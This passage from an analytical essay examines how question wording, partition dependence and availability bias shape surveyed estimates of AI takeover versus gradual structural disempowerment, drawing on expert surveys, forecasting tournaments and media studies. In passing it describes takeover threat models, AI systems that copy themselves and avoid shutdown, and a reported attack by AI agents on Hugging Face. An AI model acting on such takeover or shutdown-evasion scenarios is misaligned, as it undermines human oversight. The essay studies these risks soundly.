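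Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that wording alone can suggest different categories. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, so dividing the probability evenly gives one half. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday describes the same event but suggests seven possibilities, so dividing evenly gives one seventh. On questions of this kind, 49% of people who read the wording that suggested many possibilities gave exactly the even-split answer, compared with 19% of those who read the wording that suggested two.

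The effect persisted when people had some relevant information. In another of the 2003 studies, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it compared the candidate with all the others.

Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five 2003 studies with 603 Americans recruited online, after committing to a plan for judging the results. They consider the replication mostly successful. They found the effect again in the job study, in two of three questions on topics people knew little about, and in a study where the many-way wording should raise estimates instead of lowering them. But the effects were weaker than in 2003. They found no consistent support in the third question or in a study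 where people chose between two options with a chance of a real reward. They conclude that partition dependence is real but varies more with context than they had expected.

The failure to replicate the choice study matters because governments have to choose precautions as well as estimate probabilities. In 2003, 23% of people took the riskier option with the two-way wording and 11% with the many-way wording, but only 144 people took part. Ding and Feldman calculated that reliably testing for a difference this large would require 508 people, and their study had more. The wording of a question may therefore change what people say about a risk but not what they do about it.

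Categories can still influence how people divide things up. Ding and Feldman describe an experiment in which people picking sweets from three bowls tended to spread their choices across them. One attempt to repeat it failed and another succeeded. In a different study, experienced recruiters chose people from a wider range of universities when the applicants were grouped by university, and the same happened with gender and nationality. A funder with a list of five structural risks and one takeover risk might spread money too evenly over the six, whatever they believe about each.

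### One belief, several answers

An example shows how far an even split could move the structural share. Imagine a judge who really believes that structural risk makes up 30% of the total. When answering, the judge gives a weight of 0.4 to an even split and 0.6 to that belief. If structural risk is one category of three, the answer is:

0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 31%

If the list divides structural risk into five of seven categories, the five answers add up to:

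0.4 × 5/7 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 47%

The judge has learned nothing about AI between the two answers. If the list had one heading for structural risk and six for the other risks, the judge would give a third answer, 24%. So one person could answer 24% and another 47% even if they held the same beliefs.

The 31% is close to the judge's real belief of 30% only because structural risk happens to have one third of the headings in the three-category list. Someone who believed the structural share was 60% would answer 49% with that list and 65% with the seven-category list. A list raises the answer when structural risk's share of the headings is larger than the share of the risk the person believes is structural, and lowers it when that share is smaller.

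A single vague heading tends to lower the estimate for structural risk, and a long list of pathways tends to raise it. The car study and support theory are consistent with this, since a single heading brings fewer examples to mind. Estimates for takeover would also rise if a list separated persuasion, cyberattacks and biological weapons. These findings don't show which list gives the right answer, but they are a reason for caution about any survey with a fixed list of scenarios, including a 2020 survey of AI safety researchers.

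None of these experiments tested AI specialists, so they don't show how large the effect would be in that group. Knowledge of a subject seems to reduce the bias. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate and less biased, though they did not adjust fully for missing branches. Fox and Clemen also found less bias among people with more knowledge, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible. If specialists gave the even split a weight of only 0.1, the answers in the example would be 30% and 34%, so the choice of list would make little difference.

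It is unclear whether knowledge of AI would help in the same way. Mechanics have seen many cars that won't start, but no AI specialist has seen an AI catastrophe. However, some specialists have thought about these risks for years and may give the same estimate whatever list they see.

A simple experiment could measure the effect and show how much specialists need the methods researchers have developed to reduce it. Half the specialists, chosen at random, would see the list of three categories, and the other half would see the list of seven. An even split across the categories gives structural risk 33% on the shorter list and 71% on the longer one, a difference of 38 points. Dividing the gap between the two groups' average answers by 38 gives the weight specialists put on the even split, so a 15-point gap would imply a weight of about 0.4 and a 4-point gap about 0.1. The calculation doesn't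 require knowing the true share. All the specialists should first read the same description of the five structural pathways, because otherwise the longer list might raise the answers by reminding people of pathways they had forgotten.

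## What surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public show

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, mostly at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had occurred. The field has changed a lot since then, so the answers are now mainly of historical interest. But respondents gave probabilities for both takeover and its alternatives, which are needed to estimate takeover's share of the risk given that a catastrophe has occurred.

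Their summary of the results, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, lists five scenarios and an "other scenarios" option:

1. "Superintelligence": a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
2. Part 2 of *What failure looks like*: influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
3. Part 1 of *What failure looks like*: AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future.
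4. War: humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without developments in AI.
5. Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, other than in such a war.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other", because some respondents gave very high estimates, including at least one of 70% or more for each scenario. Respondents' median confidence in their estimates was 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

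### Did the list produce the answers?

An even split among six options gives each 16.7%, and the means for the five named scenarios are all within two points of that. Partition dependence would produce this pattern, because it pulls everyone's answers towards an even split. But disagreement would produce it too. If six equal-sized groups each put 100% on a different option, every mean would be 16.7%.

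The individual answers suggest that disagreement explains most of it. An even split would give each scenario 16.7%, but 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 77% gave at least one 5% or less. If each answer is a weighted average of an even split and the person's real belief, as in the earlier example of the judge, then someone who gives the even split a weight of 0.3 cannot go below 5% for any scenario, because 0.3 × 16.7% is 5%. On that assumption, at least 77% of respondents gave the even split a weight of 0.3 or less.

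A weight of 0.3 could still matter. It would raise the structural share by about 11 points if a researcher switched from a list where one of three categories is structural to a list where five of seven are. For comparison, the middle half of respondents' answers on "Superintelligence" ranged from 5% to 20%, a gap of 15 points.

The specialists also assigned more probability to "other scenarios" than to any named option, whereas the students and mechanics in the fault-tree experiments neglected "all other problems". That is mildly encouraging, though nobody knows how much the specialists should have assigned to it. Most of the scenarios that respondents described under this heading had no public write-up, so the respondents had evidently thought beyond the list. At least a few were variations on the first three scenarios, so the 25% includes some takeovers.

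Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Carlier and colleagues suggest that respondents may have come to expect other scenarios to happen first. Almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years. Support theory would predict the fall, but ordinary learning would also produce it, because a person who discovers a new danger should give the old one a smaller share of the probability. The finding also relies on respondents' memory of their earlier estimates.

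### Where the survey draws the line

The same survey answers can put takeover well ahead of structural risk or about level with it, depending on how the scenarios are classified. Carlier and colleagues group both parts of *What failure looks like* with "Superintelligence", because in all three scenarios misaligned AI systems take control of the future. The median respondent gave the three together 50%. But Part 1 involves no plot or culprit, and many people who worry about structural risk would count it as their best example. Its mean was 18%, compared with 16% for each of the other two, so moving it to the structural side cuts the mean share for takeover from about 50% to 32%. If an AI-driven war between states also counts as structural, the structural share comes to roughly a third, about the same as takeover's.

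Some of the wording favours takeover. The description of Part 1 excludes any case in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurs, so a slow decline that ends with AI systems seizing power counts only as a takeover. Other wording favours Part 1, which should get a larger share because it requires people to lose only "some influence" over the future, while Part 2 requires extinction or the loss of all influence.

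Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe due to AI. One reader asked whether a nuclear war in 2050 would count if a well-designed AI system would have prevented it, had anyone built one. Carlier and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. They also acknowledge problems keeping the scenarios mutually exclusive.

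The survey measures probability, but it can't show that anyone was biased, because it used one list and there is no true answer to check against. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the unpublished full paper, reports that the median respondent put about 10% on an AI catastrophe of any kind, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of about 1% for the probability a typical respondent assigned to the "Superintelligence" scenario.

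People who worked on government and policy were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, while people in technical work were slightly more concerned about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly 10% versus 15%. This could come from imagining one kind of scenario so often, but it is small compared with the disagreement between individuals.

### Percentages and odds

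A survey can reveal bias if it asks the same people about the same outcome in two ways. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, did this as part of a tournament on existential risk. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In their final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. FRI also asked 912 college graduates, whose median was 2%.

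In a follow-up, FRI showed the graduates ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10-million chance of a newborn becoming US president. The graduates then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. Their median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than their first answer.

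These answers clearly fail the standard of stability under rewording. The reason is less clear, because FRI both replaced percentages with odds and added the examples. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, describes another version that left out the lowest examples. Several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have had no sense of how small it was, or they may have used it to mean "very unlikely".

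Percentages can mislead in the same way. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI, then put the chance at perhaps 15%. Many specialists who consider themselves worried would give a lower figure.

The second format isn't necessarily worse. During the same conversation, Karger asked his interviewer to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered as correct. One guess is weak evidence, but it shows that an example can supply information and can raise an estimate as well as lower it.

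When Karger gave the interview in 2024, FRI had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in both groups because most of the experts had already thought carefully about their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be large. If the format reduced the experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

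AI's share of extinction risk may be more stable than the probabilities people give. The graduates put extinction from any cause at 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Dividing their median for AI by their median for any cause gives AI 40% of the extinction risk in the first format and 50% in the second. The superforecasters put extinction from any cause at 1%, and AI's share of that was 38%. Ratios of medians are crude, and anyone who chose the same tiny number for every risk would distort them. Still, the share changed little while the probabilities fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands, which supports asking for conditional shares. The division between takeover and structural risk could be less stable, because two ways of losing control of AI are harder to tell apart than AI and nuclear war.

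General pessimism may also affect the total more than the shares, since tournament participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons too.

Asking people about a risk can change how likely they think it is. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about plans for further research, FRI explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. A questionnaire that mentions robot uprisings but not slow decline could therefore raise people's estimates for uprisings and leave their estimates for decline near zero.

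The tournament itself has such a gap. Its main questions were about extinction and catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, so people who lost all control over their institutions but stayed alive would not count in either.

### Forecasts for 2100 and for the next thousand years

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this "adversarial collaboration" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

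Their median forecasts were far apart on one question and close on others:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work | 90% | 88% |
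| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimated probability of catastrophe by 2100 is more than 160 times the sceptics', but its estimated probability of severe harm within 1,000 years is only a third higher. The gap is smaller over the longer period partly because the concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period.

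The definitions also differ. The question about 2100 counts only extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The thousand-year question also counts misaligned AI halving the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. Rosenberg and colleagues changed the deadline and the outcomes together, so readers can't tell from the two rows how much each change contributed to the difference.

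Neither definition fits gradual disempowerment well. A world in 2100 where eight billion people live comfortably but have no say in how AI systems run the economy or the state would not count as an existential catastrophe on the first definition. Nor would it count as severe harm on the second, as long as people reported reasonable well-being. The question about displacing humans comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it asks when AI will have as much power relative to humans as humans had relative to other species in 2023. The median sceptic expects that too, about four centuries later than the median concerned participant. But the question leaves open whether AI seizes the power or receives it gradually, and some people might welcome the result.

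It would therefore be wrong to quote the 0.12% as the sceptics' estimate of the chance that AI will ever take control from humans. The reasons they gave for it are mostly grounds for doubting a fast catastrophe. They started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and many thought that killing every human would be very difficult. Neither point counts for much against a slow loss of influence. The concerned participants, by contrast, started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

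The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This could mean that the group is more easily persuaded by stories, but it may not reflect a bias. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while someone who expects no break can point to the historical record. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, lists the importance of different "stories" within each group as a subject for future research, and acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions.

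Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would change participants' minds. If an AI system autonomously influenced a democratic election, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.5%. If evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the estimate would rise to 1%. Economic growth of 4% a year or more in the United States would not change the median forecast in either group.

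An AI system that evades shutdown is much better evidence for extinction than a growing economy is, and many participants thought 4% growth would be unremarkable. Their responses are therefore weak evidence that they respond to a culprit and ignore diffuse change. One broad political condition also mattered a lot to the concerned group, whose median would rise from 25% to 40% if two major powers fought a declared war lasting at least a year.

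By the end, the concerned median had fallen from 25% to 20% and the sceptical median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the larger tournament, where four months of discussion and incentives to share good arguments did little to move either side. Bias could explain why both sides moved so little, but the forecasts don't show which side is biased.

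### The current expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves since the summer of 2025. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, which included a question about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. The question is broad enough to include slow changes, but it doesn't separate them from sudden ones.

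The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which asked about more specific dangers. Panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then directly from AI. Asking for both makes it possible to check whether the estimates are coherent. However, the word "directly" favours events with a clear culprit. If a famine followed twenty years of bad decisions by automated ministries, people would argue about whether AI had directly caused it.

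The same wave included a question closer to structural risk, about democratic backsliding in the world's ten largest economies. Unlike a permanent loss of human control, backsliding can be recognised while there is still time to act. But a high forecast would support the view that power will concentrate in a few people at least as much as it would support the view of Kulveit and colleagues.

Some of LEAP's figures are also easy to misread, because they aren't probabilities of events. For one question, panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. FRI at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording in its report after critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected. A panellist who was certain of moderate progress, but expected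 a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for "rapid".

### Worry and priority

Other surveys measure how worried people are, not how likely they think an outcome is. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in general, rather than safety specialists, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 survey, according to the news site DailyAI, more than 70% expressed significant worry about issues such as deepfakes, the manipulation of public opinion, engineered weapons and authoritarian control. About 70% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

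The first figure is weak evidence that researchers fear diffuse harms more than takeover. A researcher can worry a great deal about deepfakes because they are already common, yet see no chance that they will end human control. The items also fit poorly into the two categories. A dictator who uses AI to crush dissent acts deliberately, but the arms race that produced the technology may have had no culprit or plan.

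The second figure measures priority, which depends on what people think money can achieve as well as on the size of the risk. Someone who believes structural risk is larger might still want to fund takeover research first, because it is clearer what the researchers would do. There is no correct rating for worry or priority, so the ratings can reveal bias only if they change with the wording of the question.

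Critics suspect that the wording does matter. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers object to how the AI Impacts survey framed its questions and to its funding links with effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. Giving random halves of the sample different wordings could test the complaint about framing. The complaint about funding is a reason to look closely at the questions, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

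*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses another measure, how convincing experts find different "threat models", or accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. This is useful to anyone who has to explain the risk, but it makes it easy to confuse "plausible" with "probable", as Hertwig and Gigerenzer found people did with the Linda problem.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a March 2026 event at Harvard University about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, joined a moderated conversation for about 35 minutes and then took audience questions. Among the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event, the median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI afterwards was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

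The large gap between this result and the 2% that college graduates gave in 2022 doesn't show that public alarm rose by that much. People who choose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of the public. They also answered a different question, which assumed that AI development continues unimpeded and counted severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Surveying the audience before and after the talk can show how far their views moved, but without a comparison group it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of hearing them told well in a room full of interested people.

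The combined question also doesn't separate takeover from structural risk. Two audience members could have answered 70%, one expecting an AI system to kill everyone within a week and the other expecting governments and companies to stop needing people over the next fifty years.

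## Which risks get attention in news, research and policy

News stories, research projects and rules show which risks people attend to without being prompted by a survey question. Causes of death are a good place to start, because researchers can compare the attention each one gets with the number of people it kills.

### Quiet and dramatic causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied 41 causes of death in the United States. In one experiment they told students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked how many died from each of the other causes. They also counted the deaths that the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported on 184 days of 1975. A few of the results:

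| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Students' average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

The students overestimated deaths from causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes. They made this error with dramatic causes of death too, and their estimate for homicide was less than half the true figure.

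The other error occurs when people compare causes of death that are about equally common. Emphysema killed slightly more people than homicide, yet the students thought homicide killed almost three times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that among causes of similar frequency, the overrated ones were mostly sensational, while the underrated ones seemed to be "undramatic, quiet killers".

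People who call structural risk a quiet killer are relying on the second error. The first error would make people underestimate whichever AI risk is more likely, whether or not it makes a good story. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* (2023) found the first error in Britain, where people underestimated the share of avoidable deaths due to cancer and cardiovascular disease, and overestimated the share due to injuries, infections, drugs and alcohol. The same pattern would appear if people leaned towards dividing the deaths evenly between categories.

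Being well informed helped only a little. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common. Members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered among the best-informed citizens in town, were right 77% of the time, compared with 71% for students. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but about four in five people in both groups chose accidents. Some people were also very confident in their wrong answers. In a follow-up that Slovic and colleagues describe, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides outnumbered suicides, although suicides were about 30% more common.

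### Do newspapers cause the errors?

In 1979, Combs and Slovic extended the newspaper count to two papers on opposite coasts. According to Slovic and colleagues, diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases.

People's estimates of the number of deaths from each cause correlated closely with the number reported in the two newspapers, at about .70. With the true number of deaths held constant, the correlation rose to .89 for one newspaper and .85 for the other.

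These correlations are with people's estimates, not their errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues also compared errors with coverage in the Eugene newspaper. They measured how far each estimate lay above or below what they would expect for a cause that common. The correlations were .59 and .56 in their two groups, higher than for anything else they measured. Even a very high correlation would not show that newspapers mislead their readers, because, as Slovic and colleagues point out, editors may print what the public already considers important.

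More recent work casts doubt on the link between media coverage and people's overestimation of dramatic causes of death. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) observes that Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether people overestimate dramatic causes more than quiet ones. He searched 816 articles for replications that had also measured media coverage and found two, with 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic causes in all three countries, but people reliably overestimated those causes only in the original American data. Together, the three datasets were evidence against any difference in how much people overestimate dramatic and quiet causes.

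Pachur's further analyses suggest that people judge how common a cause of death is from deaths among people they know, not from the media. The original data fit this explanation fairly well. Students' estimates correlated at about .9 with how often other students knew someone who had died of a cause, and at about .55 with newspaper reports.

Pachur acknowledges that his method may miss some distortions because it compares only the order in which people rank the causes. The method also depends on which causes count as dramatic. He followed the 1978 paper in counting cancers as dramatic, although the Eugene newspaper reported no deaths from breast cancer. His classification did agree fairly well with how dramatic 250 people rated each cause.

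The best-known evidence that dramatic news distorts people's sense of risk is weaker than its reputation suggests. News may still distort their sense of AI risk. If people normally correct for the news by thinking of deaths among their relatives and neighbours, they can't do so for AI catastrophes, because nobody they know has died in one.

Slovic and colleagues describe what happened when scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, warned of a remote risk that new organisms would escape and contaminate the world. The public praised them at first. Then scarier scenarios attracted wider publicity, and many of those discussing the subject forgot that the danger was hypothetical. The scientists quickly regretted having mentioned it. An AI researcher who publishes a takeover scenario risks a similar reaction, though the recombinant DNA case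 doesn't show that the scientists' warning was wrong.

### Slow harms that do make the news

The imbalance in news coverage has persisted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people that year. Coverage was very similar across the three outlets, so political slant doesn't explain the pattern.

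Our World in Data gives more ordinary reasons why news coverage doesn't match what people die from. Heart disease kills almost 2,000 Americans every day, so it isn't news, and readers are more likely to click on a story about a murder. A newspaper that wrote about kidney failure every day would soon go out of business. These reasons apply even if editors and readers are right about how many people die from each cause.

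Some evidence suggests that people worry more about the risks they read about. Among American adults who often followed local crime news, 33% were extremely concerned that crime would affect them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely followed it. But someone who lives in a dangerous neighbourhood has good reason both to read about crime and to worry about it.

How researchers name the causes also affects what they find. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020), in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, looked at underlying causes such as tobacco and poor diet instead of the diseases they lead to. They found practically no relationship between how causes ranked in deaths and in media attention (correlation −0.02). Tobacco received the least attention, about 169,000 mentions a year, despite causing nearly 16% of deaths. Poor diet received the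 most, at 1.1 million, ahead of motor vehicles and firearms. Both tobacco and diet kill slowly, so slowness alone can't explain why the media neglect tobacco.

Measurements of how much attention structural risk from AI receives depend on how it is defined and which search terms are used. A search of news archives for "gradual disempowerment" would find little, while a search for job losses, deepfakes and chatbots at school would find a great deal, and all of these could count under broad definitions of structural risk. Few of these articles will discuss whether humans might permanently lose control, but the same is true of many articles about misbehaving AI systems. Testing the claim that the news favours takeover scenarios therefore requires choosing the search terms for both kinds of risk before counting, and applying an equally strict standard to each.

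### A sudden attack and a slow change

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Economists have reported an employment gap among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. The attack can be traced to a specific date, victim and culprit, but the employment gap is visible only in comparisons between groups of workers.

The attack would probably get more headlines and cause more alarm than the employment gap, but that would not prove a bias, because the attack could be stronger evidence. Suppose someone gives takeover and gradual disempowerment a 10% chance each. They think an attack like this was 60% likely if AI systems will eventually take over and 30% likely if not. The attack should raise their estimate for takeover to about 18%. They think the employment gap was 80% likely if gradual disempowerment is under way and 60% likely otherwise, because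 ordinary labour-saving technology could also produce one. The gap should raise their estimate for gradual disempowerment to only about 13%.

These numbers are invented, and someone who had long expected such attacks should barely react to one. But they illustrate why a jump in news coverage or in a poll is not enough to tell whether people are learning from an attack or overestimating the risk because the attack comes easily to mind.

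Tracking concern over time helps to distinguish the two. Slovic and colleagues note that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after a quake, then fall steadily as memories fade. Most of what people learn from a quake is still true five years later, so if their fear fades while the hazard stays the same, much of it probably came from how easily they could picture the damage. A pollster could likewise ask the same people about AI takeover soon after the attack and again a year later. A fall in concern would suggest an availability effect, unless developers had fixed the underlying problem or other news had given people reason to worry less.

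Another check is to ask people in advance how they would respond to new evidence. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, participants said beforehand how much particular events would change their estimates. Researchers could now ask the same about another attack of a given size and a doubling of the employment gap. If either happens, they can compare the planned change with the actual one. If people change their estimates much more than planned after an attack, but not after a gradual doubling of the employment gap, that would be good evidence that vividness matters. People would need to explain any surprising details of the event, since these could justify a different response.

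Availability can also lower estimates of takeover risk. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found that people on flood plains treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they need to worry about. Similarly, someone whose idea of AI danger comes from the attack on Hugging Face might prepare for more attacks on companies and dismiss anything worse, whether a full takeover or a slow loss of control.

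### Incident records and safety thresholds

Organisations often track harm from AI with incident databases, which collect reports of separate events. The July attack is easy to record this way, but the employment gap is hard to record because whoever makes the entry has to state who was harmed, when, and by which system. A graduate who never gets an interview usually can't tell whether AI was the reason. The database could include the study that found the gap, but thousands of missing jobs would then count as a single entry, the same as one case of a chatbot giving bad advice.

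Medicine has partly solved this problem. Doctors record a cause for each death, so diabetes appears in the death statistics even if newspapers don't cover it. Deaths from tobacco are harder to count because the certificate is likely to name lung cancer or heart disease, so researchers have to compare smokers with non-smokers to find out how many deaths smoking causes. Structural causes of AI harm are similarly hard to identify from individual cases. Researchers need to measure whole populations repeatedly, for example by tracking employment by age or the share of loan decisions that a human reviews. A rising number of incidents is a useful warning about harms that occur as incidents, but it can't show that those harms are growing faster than others.

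Safety frameworks have a similar limitation. In these documents, AI developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, and say what precautions they will take if a model crosses one. This approach works for dangers that testers can find by examining a model. But pressure on banks to stop reviewing loans is not a property of any model, so no test before release would detect it.

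A company could take structural risk seriously and still leave it out of its framework, because it might reasonably concentrate on dangers it can reduce by itself. If it withheld a model to avoid pushing banks into automating their decisions, for example, the banks would buy a rival's.

Governments have less reason than individual companies to neglect structural risk, since they can make rules for every company at once. A banking regulator could, for example, open a formal inquiry if humans review fewer than half of all loan decisions across the industry. Rules that apply only to what a single model can do would leave no one responsible for structural risk, even if everyone who wrote the rules thought that risk was likely.

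The news may make that outcome more likely by presenting slow harms as private problems. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a study by Calvin Isch of 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, and 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Articles about chronic diseases usually recommended changes in individual behaviour, while those about sensational risks focused more on policy.

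Some of this difference makes sense, because people can do more to lower their own risk of heart disease than to stop a terrorist. A similar difference would make less sense for structural risk from AI. Advising young workers to learn new skills may help those who follow the advice, but it doesn't reduce the competition that leads firms to replace them.

### Researchers who look away

Some neglect may begin among researchers. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit reports that people in AI safety often respond to the disempowerment argument with a "shell game", in which the hard part of the problem is always in some part of society other than the one under discussion. For example, an economist might accept that workers will lose their bargaining power but expect the state to protect them, while a political scientist might accept that the state will need its citizens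 less but expect their economic power to keep it in line. He also reports that people "flinch", or turn away from the argument without answering it.

Kulveit has a stake in the argument and calls his account subjective. He says that his co-authors sometimes noticed surprisingly similar patterns when they compared notes, but they share his view of the risk, so they may interpret a sceptical reply in the same way he does.

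Readers of *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* offered simpler explanations. One stopped after the executive summary because the scenario seemed unlikely. This reader expected AI to advance faster and power to become more concentrated, and did not expect better arguments in the rest of the text. Kulveit replied that he was describing how people engage with the argument, not why they ignore it.

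Another reader blamed the effort of reading, arguing that people see far more theories about AI than they can evaluate, that most are bad, and that a quick dismissal is usually right. This reader predicted that making the arguments 50% better would change little, while a recommendation from someone prestigious would convince many people. A defender of the paper answered that its introduction takes ten minutes to read. The reader who raised the objection had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper, knew its authors, and still did not find it easy. If this explanation is right, structural risk loses attention because it is complicated, and an equally complicated account of takeover should lose just as much.

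A third explanation is that other risks seem "more obviously real and more shovel-ready", meaning researchers can start work on them straight away. The reader who suggested this thought it was similar to Kulveit's flinch, but more conscious. They asked for a detailed picture of how the state or democracy might fail. Another reader offered a concrete story, but put the chance of anything even roughly similar at 0.1%.

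People who agree with an idea may still not work on it. One reader admitted to strongly supporting many ideas and then never mentioning them again for lack of time. Some people don't shy away from the disempowerment argument at all. A senior employee of a large technology company sent another reader a link to it, with a message that amounted to "holy smokes, we are totally screwed".

The shell game is the most testable of Kulveit's claims. Researchers could ask economists, political scientists and scholars of culture how likely markets, the state and culture each are to correct the drift in the others. Suppose economists give markets a 20% chance and the state 70%, while political scientists give the state 20% and markets 70%. Each group would be relying on the system it knows less about, and at least one would be badly wrong. If both groups gave the state 70%, they would be disagreeing with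 Kulveit rather than playing a shell game.

### Unequal attention without a mistake

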